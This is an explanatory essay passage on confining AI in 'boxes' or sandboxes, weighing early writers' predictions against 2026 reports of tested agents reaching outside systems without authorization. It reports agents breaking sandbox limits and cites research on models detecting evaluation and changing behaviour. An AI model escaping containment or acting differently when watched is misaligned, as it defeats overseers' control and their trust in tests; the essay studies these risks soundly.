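The early writers imagined a single machine in a locked room, with one wary gatekeeper and no network connection. Hardly anyone has tried to confine a commercial model that way. The idea survives only in sandboxes, the restricted computing environments where developers train or test models, and in limits on who may use the most capable systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents being tested had reached real outside systems without authorization.

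These cases don't prove that Yudkowsky and Vinge were right about boxes, because the systems had tools and tasks to complete and so were not oracles. In the terms that Bengio and colleagues use, they combined intelligence, the ability to act and some degree of goal-directedness, and an oracle is supposed to lack at least one of these. The cases also don't help anyone estimate how often a gatekeeper would give in to a machine that can only talk. Language models are already more persuasive than most people in short written conversations, but that evidence is separate from these cases.

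The cases support Lampson's warning that designers have to find every channel before they can block it. They also fit Omohundro's prediction that a machine with a harmless task may treat a restriction as one more problem to solve. They don't establish that the machines had a general drive to gain resources or freedom, because an agent could also have exceeded its limits by pursuing its assigned task or by misunderstanding what those limits were.

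Chalmers and Yampolskiy had both hoped that a box could hold early systems long enough for people to study them. The events of 2026 count against that hope as a forecast of what developers would do, but they are much weaker evidence that such confinement is impossible. No machine, however clever, can reach another company's computers over a network it isn't connected to, and Armstrong's crude precautions would have removed that connection.

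The early writers usually pictured one oracle answering one question at a time, but a company may run an agent an enormous number of times in training and testing, which gives a sandbox many more chances to fail. If a sandbox holds in 9,999 runs out of 10,000, a company should expect about ten failures in 100,000 runs. A sandbox that would be quite good for an oracle answering one question a day may therefore be inadequate for a modern agent.

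Confining a model to a sandbox doesn't guarantee reliable tests either. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. Chalmers had feared that a model might plan to win its release, but even without such a plan, developers' tests may show only how the model behaves in a sandbox.
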